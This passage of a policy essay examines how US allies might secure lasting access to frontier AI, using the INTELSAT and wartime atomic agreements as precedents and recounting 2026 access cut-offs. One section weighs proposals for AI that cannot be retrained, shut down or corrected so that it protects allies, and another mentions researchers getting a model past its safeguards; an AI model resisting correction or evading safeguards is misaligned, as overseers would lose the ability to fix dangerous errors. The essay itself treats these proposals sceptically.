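However, their model has two identical countries, each of which tolerates the other's use of the clause because it may need the clause itself one day. If a power shift reduced the value of future cooperation to the leader from 20 points to 4, no fee would work in the example, because the leader would rather leave than lose even the usual 5 points. An escape clause can help an agreement survive a temporary crisis, such as the rationing of models in June 2026, but it can't keep the leader in an agreement it no longer needs.

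### The satellite agreements of 1964 and 1971

Western Europe once got much better terms from the United States by first accepting a temporary agreement. In the early 1960s, the United States was the only country that had developed and launched communication satellites, according to the U.S. State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*. European countries were years behind. They could use American satellites soon if they joined a global system, but they did not want to make American control permanent.

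They also objected to some of the first American proposals. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* relays reports that Sweden and Austria had refused to join a system that reserved half its capacity for the American government. A British official said a European conference had considered the idea a "political non-starter".

In August 1964, governments signed an interim agreement that created the organisation later known as INTELSAT (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Members owned the satellites and voted in proportion to what they paid. Comsat, a private company that Congress had set up for the purpose, represented the United States, managed the system and held more than half of the shares.

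Major decisions, such as budgets and the choice of satellites, needed votes exceeding the biggest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points. Comsat could therefore block any major decision, but it needed partners with 12.5 per cent of the votes to pass one. It would have kept this veto until its share fell below 43.75 per cent, when the other members could have outvoted it by the required margin.

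The Europeans' main protection was a timetable. A committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. The members also agreed that any permanent arrangement would let every party contribute to general policy.

The talks on Intelsat's definitive agreements took 27 months, though the first head of the American delegation had expected to finish in one meeting, according to Abbott Washburn, who led the delegation at the end (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). The 1971 agreements capped each member's vote at 40 per cent and ended the United States' veto. Comsat would run the system for six more years before an international secretariat took over. The United States had wanted a single global system but agreed that members could launch regional satellites, as the Europeans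 wished.

Europe won these terms even though, according to a history published by the European Space Agency, the United States still controlled the technology at the start of the 1970s. A communications network becomes more useful as more countries join, and membership grew from 69 to 79 during the talks. Washburn explained that Comsat's managers expected other countries' use to grow faster than America's, so the American share would fall in any case. Washington also had to consider that the Soviet Union might offer countries a rival network.

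An ally that signs a temporary AI agreement may instead lose bargaining power over time. A Korean customer brings an American AI company revenue, but doesn't make its models more useful to Americans the way a Korean ground station made satellites more useful to American callers. If AI also replaces allied suppliers, the United States will need its partners less at each renegotiation. A Chinese alternative could still improve the allies' terms, as the prospect of a Soviet network may have done in the satellite talks.

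The 1964 agreement also remained in force until a new one replaced it, so the United States kept its control while the talks dragged on. A declining ally could seek the same rule in an AI agreement. A leader that wanted to worsen the ally's terms would then have to persuade the ally or leave. But the 1964 agreement let any member leave with three months' notice. An ally would want a much longer notice period, perhaps three years, to give it time to find substitutes.

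Weak rules can also help the stronger side later. INTELSAT could advise against a member's separate satellite system but could not forbid it. By 1985, American regulators had approved private systems that might compete with INTELSAT. Washburn noted that the United States could go ahead with these systems even if INTELSAT, which then had 110 member countries, found that they would cause it significant harm.

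### Making a broken promise expensive

If the leader will be able to leave or ignore an agreement, the ally needs to give it a reason not to. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead to threaten their survival. They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the United States would incur the cost and whether that cost would depend on its later behaviour.

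Suppose that the leader would save 50 points by refusing to deliver an ally's package after the shift, and that each signal costs 60 points:

| Signal | When the leader pays | Would it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks the promise | Yes, because 60 is more than 50 |
| Sunk cost, such as mobilising troops | At once, whatever it does later | No, because the money is gone either way |
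| Instalment cost, such as maintaining a foreign base | Over time, whatever it does later | No, for the same reason |
| Reducible cost, such as a deposit | At once, with a refund if it keeps the promise | Yes, because it would lose 60 to save 50 |

Sunk costs can sometimes show that a government is sincere, because an insincere one would not accept them. Patell and Guest find that this fails when a decisive lead is at stake. A government that planned to abuse its lead would also accept the costs, because it would gain even more from being trusted in the meantime.

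Tying hands and deposits both face the "power shift problem". A penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and foreign disapproval matters less to a state that no longer needs other states. This is a serious problem for a promise not to dominate anyone, because the gains from domination could be enormous. It is less serious for a promise of access to AI models, since a much richer leader might also find it easier to afford to keep that promise.

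The "type shift problem" is that the leader's intentions may change. New people take office, and power may change the people who already hold it. If each new administration had a 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, there would be only a 66 per cent chance that four in a row would keep it. Soon after the Second World War, for example, the United States ended the atomic cooperation that Roosevelt had promised Britain at Quebec in 1943. A three-year agreement would normally have to survive only one change of president.

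Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", which would make abuse difficult or impossible instead of just discouraging it. For example, the United States could build AI systems that lack certain military abilities or refuse to use them against other countries. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and outsiders would have to confirm that no secret system existed. A restricted system might also help build a successor without the same restrictions.

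They conclude that the United States would struggle to reassure an adversary that was certain the United States would become dominant and had bad intentions. If the adversary had doubts, which is more realistic, partial measures could be enough. They could also be enough for an ally, since even a moderate rise in its trust lowers the threshold at which it should settle.

### Allied control over data centres

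One kind of deposit could stay in place indefinitely. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its commitments, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This would avoid the risk, present with ordinary deposits, that the leader behaves well only until it gets its money back.

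Suppose the leader keeps chips in Japan that are worth 100 points to it, and breaking a promise to Japan would save it 50. It would keep the promise, because breaking it would mean losing the chips. But chips age quickly, and if these were worth only 40 points two years later, the leader would gain by breaking the promise. So the agreement would have to require the leader to keep a fixed share of its newest chips in Japan. The leader might also try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to act before Japan could destroy them.

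Forethought goes further and proposes that allies demand kill switches on data centres in the United States, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. The allies could then destroy the data centres if Washington withdrew their access to AI. Forethought expects this demand to become realistic only once the world has fully recognised AI's strategic importance.

The threat might not be believable even then. Using the switch would destroy the systems Japan wanted access to and make an enemy of a much stronger country. The United States could exploit this by reducing access a little at a time, so that no single step seemed worth such a response. A switch would also be a tempting target for Chinese hackers.

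An automatic mechanism would act without waiting for a human decision. Patell and Guest consider systems that would lock or damage important American assets if they detected an American first strike. They compare this with the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return if a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted otherwise. The obvious danger is a false alarm, and it would be very hard to persuade Washington to accept a mechanism that could cripple American data centres by mistake.

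### AI that refuses to harm allies

Forethought has a second plan in case allies lose their economic and military leverage anyway. Allies should insist that any future superintelligence refuse to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. They could also ask that it guarantee them equal access to frontier AI. These protections would keep an ally safe however far behind it fell.

Forethought has strong doubts about its own proposal. The United States would be bound only if it could not retrain the AI, turn it off, replace it, or destroy the data centres it runs on. To check this, inspectors would have to judge whether people and other AI systems could together overcome the AI protecting the allies, which would be like predicting "who would win this civil war". Forethought thinks a gradual transfer of control to AI is more realistic, with no clear point at which people could no longer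 take it back.

Patell and Guest add that the same technology could permanently lock in badly chosen principles. Developers also need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct dangerous mistakes, and this kind of guarantee would deliberately remove that ability. An ally might be safer accepting the risk that America breaks its promises than relying on an AI that nobody could correct.

A weaker version is possible now. Developers publish model specifications, which describe how they want their models to behave, and Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to them. Forethought wants allies to demand to see the specifications of powerful models that the American government uses. A later government could change these documents, but it might have to do so openly, which would at least warn allies.

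### Comparing four forms of agreement

An ally can combine these ideas, but it helps to compare four simple forms first. Suppose each form, in full, would take 15 points from the ally. As before, the early package is worth 100, and the late one is worth 80 after a slow shift and nothing after a fast one. The leader keeps a long-term promise with probability 0.6 if the shift is slow and 0.2 if it is fast.

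- **Fixed long-term promise.** The ally pays 15 points at once for the whole early package.
- **Renewable terms.** The ally pays 5 points now and 10 at renewal. After a slow shift, the leader renews on the late terms and keeps these shorter promises with probability 0.8. After a fast shift, it offers nothing.
- **Terms triggered by measured AI capability.** The ally pays 5 points now. If tests show in time that AI has passed an agreed level, it pays another 10 and the leader owes it the early package. The tests work in time with probability 0.9 in a slow shift and 0.5 in a fast one.
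- **Assets handed over at once.** The ally pays 15 points for factories, training and cyber defences worth 30, with no further promises. Earlier calculations treated such assets as worthless without a decisive lead, but a factory would still be useful, so here they are worth 10 in that case.

| Form of agreement | Slow shift | Fast shift | No shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed long-term promise | 45 | 5 | −15 |
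| Renewable terms | 49 | −5 | −5 |
| Triggered terms | 40 | 0 | −5 |
| Assets handed over at once | 15 | 15 | −5 |
| Waiting | 33 | 0 | 0 |

Renewable terms do best in a slow shift, but only because the leader is more likely to keep short promises. If the probability of the leader keeping a short promise were below 0.75 instead of 0.8, the fixed promise would be better. In a fast shift, the first renewal comes too late to help.

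Triggered terms let the ally delay most of its payment until it has evidence that it needs the agreement. Like a payment that depends on the lead, they could suit two governments with different forecasts. But the trigger has to come well before a decisive lead, while the ally can still respond if the leader refuses to deliver.

The two sides would also have to agree on a test. Discussing weapons that can fire only in defence, Patell and Guest warn that each side will favour conditions it secretly knows how to cheat. They expect simple factual tests to be easier to agree on than broad judgements. An AI agreement could therefore use a score on a test that independent evaluators run inside the companies, rather than a judgement about whether the United States has become dominant. The leader could still delay the test or keep its best model out of it.

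The best form of agreement depends on which kind of shift the ally expects. If it gives a slow shift a 50 per cent chance, a fast one 20 per cent and no shift 30 per cent, renewable terms are worth 22 points on average, a fixed promise 19 and assets alone 9. If it instead gives a fast shift 50 per cent and a slow one 20 per cent, assets alone are worth 9 points on average, a fixed promise 7 and renewable terms 5.8.

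The mixed deal from the earlier example delivers 30 points at once and promises the other 70. If the ally gave up 15 points for it, the deal would be worth 57 points in a slow shift, 29 in a fast one and −5 if no shift came. The leader would probably ask for more. An ally that thought a fast shift more likely, as in the second set of chances, could give up about 15 points more for this deal than for the assets alone and be no worse off.

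## Britain's atomic agreements with the United States, 1941 to 1958

Britain first faced the choice between settling and waiting in 1941, when its atomic research was ahead of America's but nobody could be sure how powerful a bomb would be or when anyone could build one. In 1943 it made a mixed deal with the United States. British scientists joined the American project within months, but the rest of what Britain wanted depended on American promises.

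### The MAUD report

In 1939 Sir Henry Tizard, who advised the British government on air defence, put the odds against an atomic bomb at 100,000 to 1. Physicists generally thought a bomb would take tons of uranium. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of a rare form of uranium might be enough. The government asked a committee of scientists, code-named MAUD, to investigate.

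In July 1941, the *MAUD Committee Report* (Nuclear Museum, 1941) concluded that a bomb with 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A factory costing about £5 million could make enough for three bombs a month, and the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee's members wrote that they had begun with "more skepticism than belief", and they admitted that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale.

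The committee was right that a bomb would work, but it underestimated the time, the bomb's power and the cost. The United States tested the first bomb in July 1945, about a year and a half after the committee's date, and the Hiroshima bomb was roughly eight times as powerful as predicted. The American programme cost nearly $2 billion, or about £500 million at the wartime exchange rate, though this paid for far more than the one factory in the committee's £5 million estimate. The error about cost mattered most for Britain's bargaining position, because Britain could afford £5 million without help.

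Prime Minister Winston Churchill approved a British atomic bomb programme in August 1941. He wrote in a minute, which he made public four years later and which is reprinted in Papers Past's *BRITAIN’S PART*, that he was personally "quite content with the existing explosives" but did not want to stand in the way of improvement. His scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, expected more from the bomb and later told the Americans that Britain wanted it mainly to restrain the Soviet Union after the war. So the government was fairly confident that a bomb could be built, but its leading members disagreed about how much it would shift power.

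### Roosevelt's offer

The MAUD committee recommended closer collaboration with the United States, and Britain passed its report to Washington. Until then, American scientists had worked mostly on nuclear energy. By autumn, a committee advising the US government thought fission bombs might become the main factor in military action within a few years, according to a report in the National Security Archive. In November the same committee estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. That was at least twice the British figure.

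On 11 October 1941, President Roosevelt wrote to Churchill to suggest that the two countries coordinate their atomic work or even conduct it jointly. He thought the letter important enough to have an official deliver it by hand. Churchill did not reply until December, and then offered only general assurances. The two countries went on exchanging information but kept their programmes separate.

The historian Brown thinks the British felt they were ahead in the science and that imperialism kept them from seeing economic realities. But Atomic Archive's *The British Mission* describes a growing recognition in Britain that the expensive development work would need American industry. British officials also doubted that the Americans could keep the secret, though Soviet spies had already penetrated Britain's own programme. And they feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs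 after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone.

The fear of an American withdrawal was a good reason to keep some independent capability, but Britain could have asked for that as part of a joint project. Britain's belief that it was ahead was a poor reason to wait, because its lead was in knowledge, and it had just given away the most valuable part in a report. Unlike a supply of machines, this knowledge could not be cut off later. Sharing the report weakened Britain's bargaining position, but London feared a German bomb, and the report made it more likely that the Allies would have one first.

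### A dwindling asset

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, money for the American project became plentiful. The US government planned to spend $85 million in 1942 and 1943, about four times what the MAUD committee had thought a factory would cost. British scientists who visited early in 1942 saw everything they asked to see, and the pace of the work astonished them.

In June 1942 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share atomic information without restriction, but they did not write the agreement down. Kimball (2007), in *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, explains that the Americans running the bomb project could therefore not know about it, or pretend not to.

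On 30 July Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset". He wrote that Britain still had "a real contribution to make to a 'merger'" but would soon have little or none. His warning is a clear example of the argument for settling early. Anderson knew that power was shifting, in which direction and roughly how fast, and he wanted to make a deal while Britain still had something to offer.

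But his warning came too late. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant had already decided that they no longer needed British help. In October they persuaded Roosevelt to develop the bomb independently. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, saw little reason to share more than necessary when the United States was doing "ninety percent of the work".

Britain's leverage had therefore collapsed within about a year of Roosevelt's letter and almost three years before the first bomb test. An official in London who treated the bomb's completion date as the deadline would have thought Britain had plenty of time. To apply the yearly rule for an ally, the official would have had to estimate the chance that the Americans would stop needing British science in the coming year.

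In December 1942 Roosevelt limited the exchange to information that Britain could use during the war, even if this slowed the American project. The Americans stopped sharing what they knew about plutonium, bomb design and several production methods. Churchill (1943), in *Prime Minister Churchill to the President’s Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, complained that the War Department was asking for news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs". Britain stopped sending scientists to the United States, which slowed the work there, and the Americans responded by ending what remained of the exchange. By June 1943 work had stopped at an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, which relied on American materials and data.

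British officials also estimated what it would take to go on alone. A uranium separation plant would now cost up to £53 million, including research, ten times the MAUD estimate. Britain would have to build its plutonium reactor in Canada, which would take up to five years. The whole programme would need 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and Britain was already short of both. The officials unanimously recommended approaching the Americans again first.

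### The Quebec Agreement

Britain still had a few things the Americans wanted. By March 1943 Bush and Conant thought that James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and one or two of his colleagues could help enough to justify telling them how the bomb worked. The firm building the American separation plant also wanted British comments on its design.

According to Kimball, Churchill took the studies of an independent British project to Washington in May to put pressure on Roosevelt. The threat to proceed alone was not very believable, since Britain could hardly have done so during the war. Roosevelt agreed again to share information, but he did not tell Bush, and American policy stayed the same until July. On 19 August the two leaders signed a written agreement at Quebec, their third promise to cooperate.

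The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), gave Britain a formal say in how the United States used the bomb:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Use of the bomb | Neither country would use it against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent |
| Third parties | Neither would pass on information without the other's consent |
| Scientific research | "Full and effective" exchange between people working on the same part of the project |
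| Large production plants | Exchange only through special arrangements that a joint committee approved |
| Commercial benefits after the war | The president would decide what was fair to Britain |

Britain gave up most on the last two subjects. Cherwell and Churchill had told the Americans that Britain wanted weapons after the war, not profits, so they may not have thought the commercial clause a great sacrifice. The limits on plant information were more serious, because a country that wants its own bomb has to know how to build and run the plants. As the Americans saw it, nothing in the agreement contradicted the policy Britain had complained about. The preamble tied the project to "the present War", and the text did not specify whether the two countries would keep working together afterwards.

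The ban on telling third parties also conflicted with Britain's secret promise to share nuclear information with France after the war in return for the use of French patents. When the Americans found out in 1944, Britain broke its promise to France in order to keep its agreement with the United States.

In a May 1944 minute that Kimball quotes, Churchill told Cherwell that Britain could not get better terms and that others might later judge him "too confiding". He added that he had "no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us".

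The agreement did quickly give British scientists experience of work on the bomb. Chadwick put aside any hope of a separate British bomb during the war and sent as many scientists as the Americans would take, partly so that younger ones could bring that experience home. Four members of the British team became group leaders at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. William Penney, who worked there on the effects of explosions, later led the design of Britain's own bomb. The team's knowledge had gaps, for example in how to work plutonium metal, but no American government could take back what they had learned.

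In the invented example, an ally that receives 30 units in advance comes out ahead even if the leader breaks every remaining promise. The Quebec Agreement probably left Britain ahead in much the same way.

### The missing memorandum and the McMahon Act

In September 1944, at his home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt promised Churchill that collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after the defeat of Japan, a commitment missing from the Quebec Agreement. On paper this was an excellent settlement, because it had no end date and could be ended only if both countries agreed.

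However, only two of Roosevelt's advisers knew about the memorandum, and one of them barely remembered it. After Roosevelt died in April 1945, American officials could not find their copy. Stimson had to ask the British for one, and Churchill sent it to him in July, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The American original turned up years later among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide. Someone had apparently seen "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the project, and filed the memorandum as a document about naval guns.

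Britain tried to get a new promise from President Truman. In November 1945 Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a short statement calling for "full and effective cooperation". State Department minutes of the joint committee show that Britain had by then told the Americans it would set up its own research establishment with a reactor.

When Britain asked for help with its plutonium plants, Truman replied that the phrase "full and effective cooperation" in their 1945 agreement covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, also gives reasons for American reluctance that had little to do with bad faith. Officials hoped to negotiate international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, and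 they worried about putting plutonium plants in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Attlee answered that Britain had voluntarily given up its own wartime work and was now entitled to the results.

In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred the government from giving atomic information to any other country. Some of the British scientists still on the project lost access to papers they had written days before. The arrest of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, had made sharing politically impossible, and most members of Congress did not know that Roosevelt had promised Britain anything.

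The British had relied on one man, the president. If there had been an 80 per cent chance that he would want to keep his promise, but only a 50 per cent chance that Congress would let him, the chance of the promise being kept would have been 40 per cent. In the invented example, an ally that considered only the president would settle if it thought a decisive lead was more than 24 per cent likely. If it also considered Congress, that threshold would rise to 38 per cent.

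### Bargaining over uranium

Britain still had one strong source of bargaining power, its share of uranium ore. Under a July 1946 arrangement, it received half of the new ore the two countries obtained together, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Britain could not yet use nearly that much, so ore piled up there while the American programme ran short. In late 1947, the United States reopened negotiations, largely to gain access to the British stockpile.

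Under the January 1948 arrangement, the United States obtained most of the available ore and Britain cut its stocks to what it needed at the time. The arrangement replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information in nine areas. Arneson admits that the Americans were more restrictive in practice than Britain would have liked, which he attributes to the McMahon Act.

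Britain had used its best remaining leverage on negotiators who could not legally offer what it wanted. Holding back the ore until Congress changed the law might have worked better, but it would also have slowed the American weapons programme, which Britain relied on for protection, just as the Cold War was beginning.

### The road to the 1958 agreement

On 8 January 1947, a week after the McMahon Act took effect, Attlee and five other ministers secretly decided that Britain would build its own bomb. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had said that he did not want any successor of his "to be talked to or at" by an American secretary of state as he had been. The scientists who had worked at Los Alamos gave the programme a good start, but Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, seven years after the Americans.

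British leaders hoped the test would persuade Washington to restore the partnership, but a month later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which put Britain years behind again. American public opinion was another obstacle. In a September 1949 poll, 72 per cent of Americans had opposed sharing atomic secrets with England, and in 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, turned out to have spied for the Soviet Union.

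The British government decided in July 1954 to develop its own hydrogen bomb and first tested a successful design in November 1957. The month before that test, the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which made Americans worry about their lead in technology. Congress amended the McMahon Act in 1958, and in July Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which let them exchange nuclear materials and technology as well as information. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, called it "the Great Prize".

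### Three explanations of what went wrong and right

Anderson's warning supports the view that Britain waited too long. It could have had a joint project in October 1941, but by August 1943 it had to accept much narrower terms. Still, the delay probably did less lasting harm than it seems. The McMahon Act cut off foreign countries from American atomic information regardless of what Roosevelt had agreed, so an earlier joint project would probably have ended in 1946 too. Starting earlier would mainly have given British engineers more time in the American plants, and they would have come home knowing more.

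Others blame the way Britain settled, through secret agreements that depended on the president's word. According to UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943), the Quebec Agreement took effect on the day the leaders signed it, and Britain published it only in 1954. Kimball writes that Congress and Truman were "either ignorant or dismissive" of the agreements when they ended cooperation. If Congress was merely ignorant, telling it about them might have saved the exchange of information.

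When a congressional committee learned about the Quebec Agreement in May 1947, its members were furious that Britain had a veto over American bombs. An agreement made openly in 1943 would almost certainly not have included the veto. Britain never used it to stop anything, so trading it for a law that allowed cooperation to continue would have been a good exchange. But neither government could have debated the bomb in public during the war, so Churchill could not offer that trade.

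The third explanation is that Britain's own capability restored the partnership. The 1952 test is evidence against a simple version of this, because it changed so little. Sputnik and the British hydrogen bomb came so close together that it is impossible to tell from their dates which mattered more. But America's other allies faced the same Soviet threat in 1958, and none got an agreement nearly as broad. Washington probably wanted help again because of the Soviet challenge, and it turned to Britain because of the British programme.

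Britain therefore got better terms after the shift than before it, which the invented example does not allow for. This was possible because the American lead was large but not decisive. The Soviet Union ended the American monopoly in 1949, and the United States did not try to stop Britain from building a bomb. But Britain went twelve years with almost no American help, and a leader that could prevent others from catching up might never have given it a second chance to bargain.

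### Where the comparison with AI fails

In the 1940s the US government controlled the American atomic project, so Roosevelt could offer Britain a share in it and Congress could end the sharing with a single law. Private companies own today's leading AI models and earn money by selling access to customers in allied countries, so they have a reason to oppose a cut-off, although Congress could still impose one. During the war, commercial interests discouraged sharing. American officials suspected that Wallace Akers, who ran the British project and came from the chemical company ICI, wanted to use American research to build a profitable industry. Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told the British that some American officials who expected to return to big business after the war wanted to keep control of the commercial uses of atomic energy.

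AI negotiations today also have no close equivalent to wartime secrecy. An ally can negotiate openly, ask Congress to approve the agreement and learn much of what the leading models can do by using them. It is under less pressure to give its knowledge away than Britain was, because Britain was trying to help build a bomb before Germany did. But the war also gave the United States a reason to accept help quickly, and peacetime negotiations can take years.

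Britain's main asset in 1941 was knowledge, which it could hand over only once. Allies' assets today, such as Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, are more like the uranium, because American companies need new deliveries every year. The leverage they provide should fade more slowly than Britain's scientific advantage did, unless AI leads to substitutes.

AI differs most from the bomb in what a follower gains by catching up. Britain's first atomic bomb came seven years after America's and its hydrogen bomb five, but either weapon could destroy a city, and a country does not need the most advanced bomb to deter an attack. An AI system five years behind the frontier would give an ally little protection against attackers using current models. If the shift takes only a year or two, an ally that starts building its own systems after losing access, as Britain did with the bomb in 1947,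 will probably not finish in time to use them in bargaining.

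## What allied governments have chosen in 2025 and 2026

Congress ended Britain's access to American atomic research by passing a law in 1946. In 2026, the US government needed only an unpublished order to shut every foreign national out of Anthropic's two newest models. The order lasted less than three weeks, but it is the best evidence allies have of how the US government treats access to frontier models when it is worried about security.

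### The cut-off of June 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, which makes them useful to both defenders and attackers. In April 2026 the company gave about 50 organisations early access to one, Mythos Preview, through Project Glasswing. Within two months the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June the company extended the scheme to organisations abroad, many of them in power, water and health care. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a Financial Times list of the countries that includes Japan, South Korea, Canada and the Netherlands.

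| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries |
| 9 June | It releases Mythos 5 to a few partners and Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards, to the public |
| 12 June | Washington bars all foreign nationals from both new models, and Anthropic suspends them for everyone |
| 26 June | Washington allows more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 |
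| 30 June | Washington lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, while many foreign Glasswing partners still wait for Mythos 5 |

Washington acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding. The company suspended the models for Americans too because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

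The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests the government probably relied on a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. The Commerce Department had often used this power to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. The order covered citizens of allied countries, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

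The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* describes American security firms that kept the older Mythos Preview while a European agency lost it. Anthropic seemed to be deciding case by case. The European Union had just received an offer of access after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

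Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the Trump administration controlled which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How far allies should lower their trust

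Anthropic had offered allies access, but the US government overruled it in June. Washington had made the allies no promise of its own. An ally that signs a contract with an American company therefore has to estimate both how likely the company is to want to deliver and how likely the government is to let it. Relying on the company alone is similar to Britain's mistake in the 1940s, when it relied on the president and overlooked Congress.

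In a commitment problem, the stronger side breaks its word because it gains from doing so. Chatham House gives other reasons for Washington's reversals, including anxiety about China and a lack of clarity about what the models could do. A government that acts from alarm may reverse itself when it learns more, as Washington did. But in June 2026 the United States still needed allied chipmaking equipment and faced a close race with China. If it will cut off its allies under those conditions, they can hardly expect better treatment once it no longer needs them.

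One event should still change an ally's estimate of h, the chance that the leader honours an agreement, only moderately. Suppose Japanese officials initially see a two-thirds chance that the United States is a reliable partner, which would keep an agreement with probability 0.8, and a one-third chance that it is an unreliable one, which would keep it with probability 0.2. Their initial h is therefore 0.6. If they expect a reliable partner to impose a cut-off like June's in one year out of five and an unreliable one to do so in three years out of five, the cut-off lowers h to 0.44. If a reliable partner would have a 75% chance of lifting the cut-off within three weeks and an unreliable one a 50% chance, the quick reversal raises h to 0.5.

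In the invented example, this raises the threshold at which the ally should settle from a 0.29 to a 0.33 chance of a decisive lead. An ally that was already fairly sure of such a lead would have no reason to change its decision.

Allies can learn more from the episode about what to ask for. Glasswing partners that had repaired their software with Mythos Preview kept the repairs after the order, whether or not they lost access to the model. The first 50 partners had two months to make repairs, but the foreign organisations that joined on 2 June had ten days at most and had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they could start.

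### The British testers

Unlike other allies, Britain can learn early what new American models can do, because its AI Security Institute tests them before their release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the official aim was to make sure the systems were secure before companies shared them with partners. A blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", appears in Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

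Washington dropped the request within about three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relies on a Telegraph report. If Japanese officials gave this second restriction and reversal as much weight as the first, their h would fall to 0.4 and their threshold would rise to 0.38. The second episode probably deserves less weight, because it was a request about unreleased models and nobody lost a service they were using.

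For an ally that prefers to wait, however, the September request was the more worrying of the two, because waiting is attractive mainly if the ally can see the shift coming. Under the yearly rule, an ally with a 50 per cent chance of a reliable warning could wait until the chance of a lead in the coming year reached about 17 per cent. If the chance of a warning is really 25 per cent, because Washington might withhold the models just when they become most informative, that threshold falls to about 11 per cent. The request therefore gives an ally less reason to trust an early agreement, but also less reason to think it can safely do without one.

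### Agreements with Britain, Japan and South Korea

All three countries had signed technology agreements with the United States by the time of the June order. Britain signed a memorandum called the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. Japan signed a similar one on 28 October, and South Korea did so on 29 October. The governments agreed to cooperate on AI research, policy and exports, and to strengthen links between their AI testing institutes.

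The memoranda are non-binding statements of intent and do not guarantee anyone access to frontier models. The June order made no exception for British, Japanese or South Korean citizens. The British memorandum was supposed to take effect alongside progress on a wider trade agreement. In December 2025, newspapers reported that Washington had suspended the memorandum because it wanted more concessions on trade issues that had little to do with AI.

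That December the United States also launched Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Britain, Japan and South Korea signed. It too is a political statement, and it covers what allies supply without guaranteeing them the models they want in return. A newer accord seems to have a similar focus. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the Financial Times.

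These agreements fix too little to count as early settlements, even failed ones. An ally that signed one gave up and received very little, so it is in nearly the same position as an ally that waited. As Fearon warned, states readily sign a deal when neither side expects the deal to constrain it.

Allies made their large concessions in trade deals. In 2025 Japan promised $550 billion of investment in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, mainly in return for lower tariffs. A government could reasonably put its car industry first, but investment on this scale was also one of the best things either country could offer in return for guaranteed access to AI, and neither can easily offer it again.

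Allies have had difficulty partly because Washington has not settled its own rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that in October the administration had still not published its framework for controlling new models. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. An ally seeking a binding guarantee that month would have been asking officials to promise an exception to unpublished rules.

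### South Korea's delay

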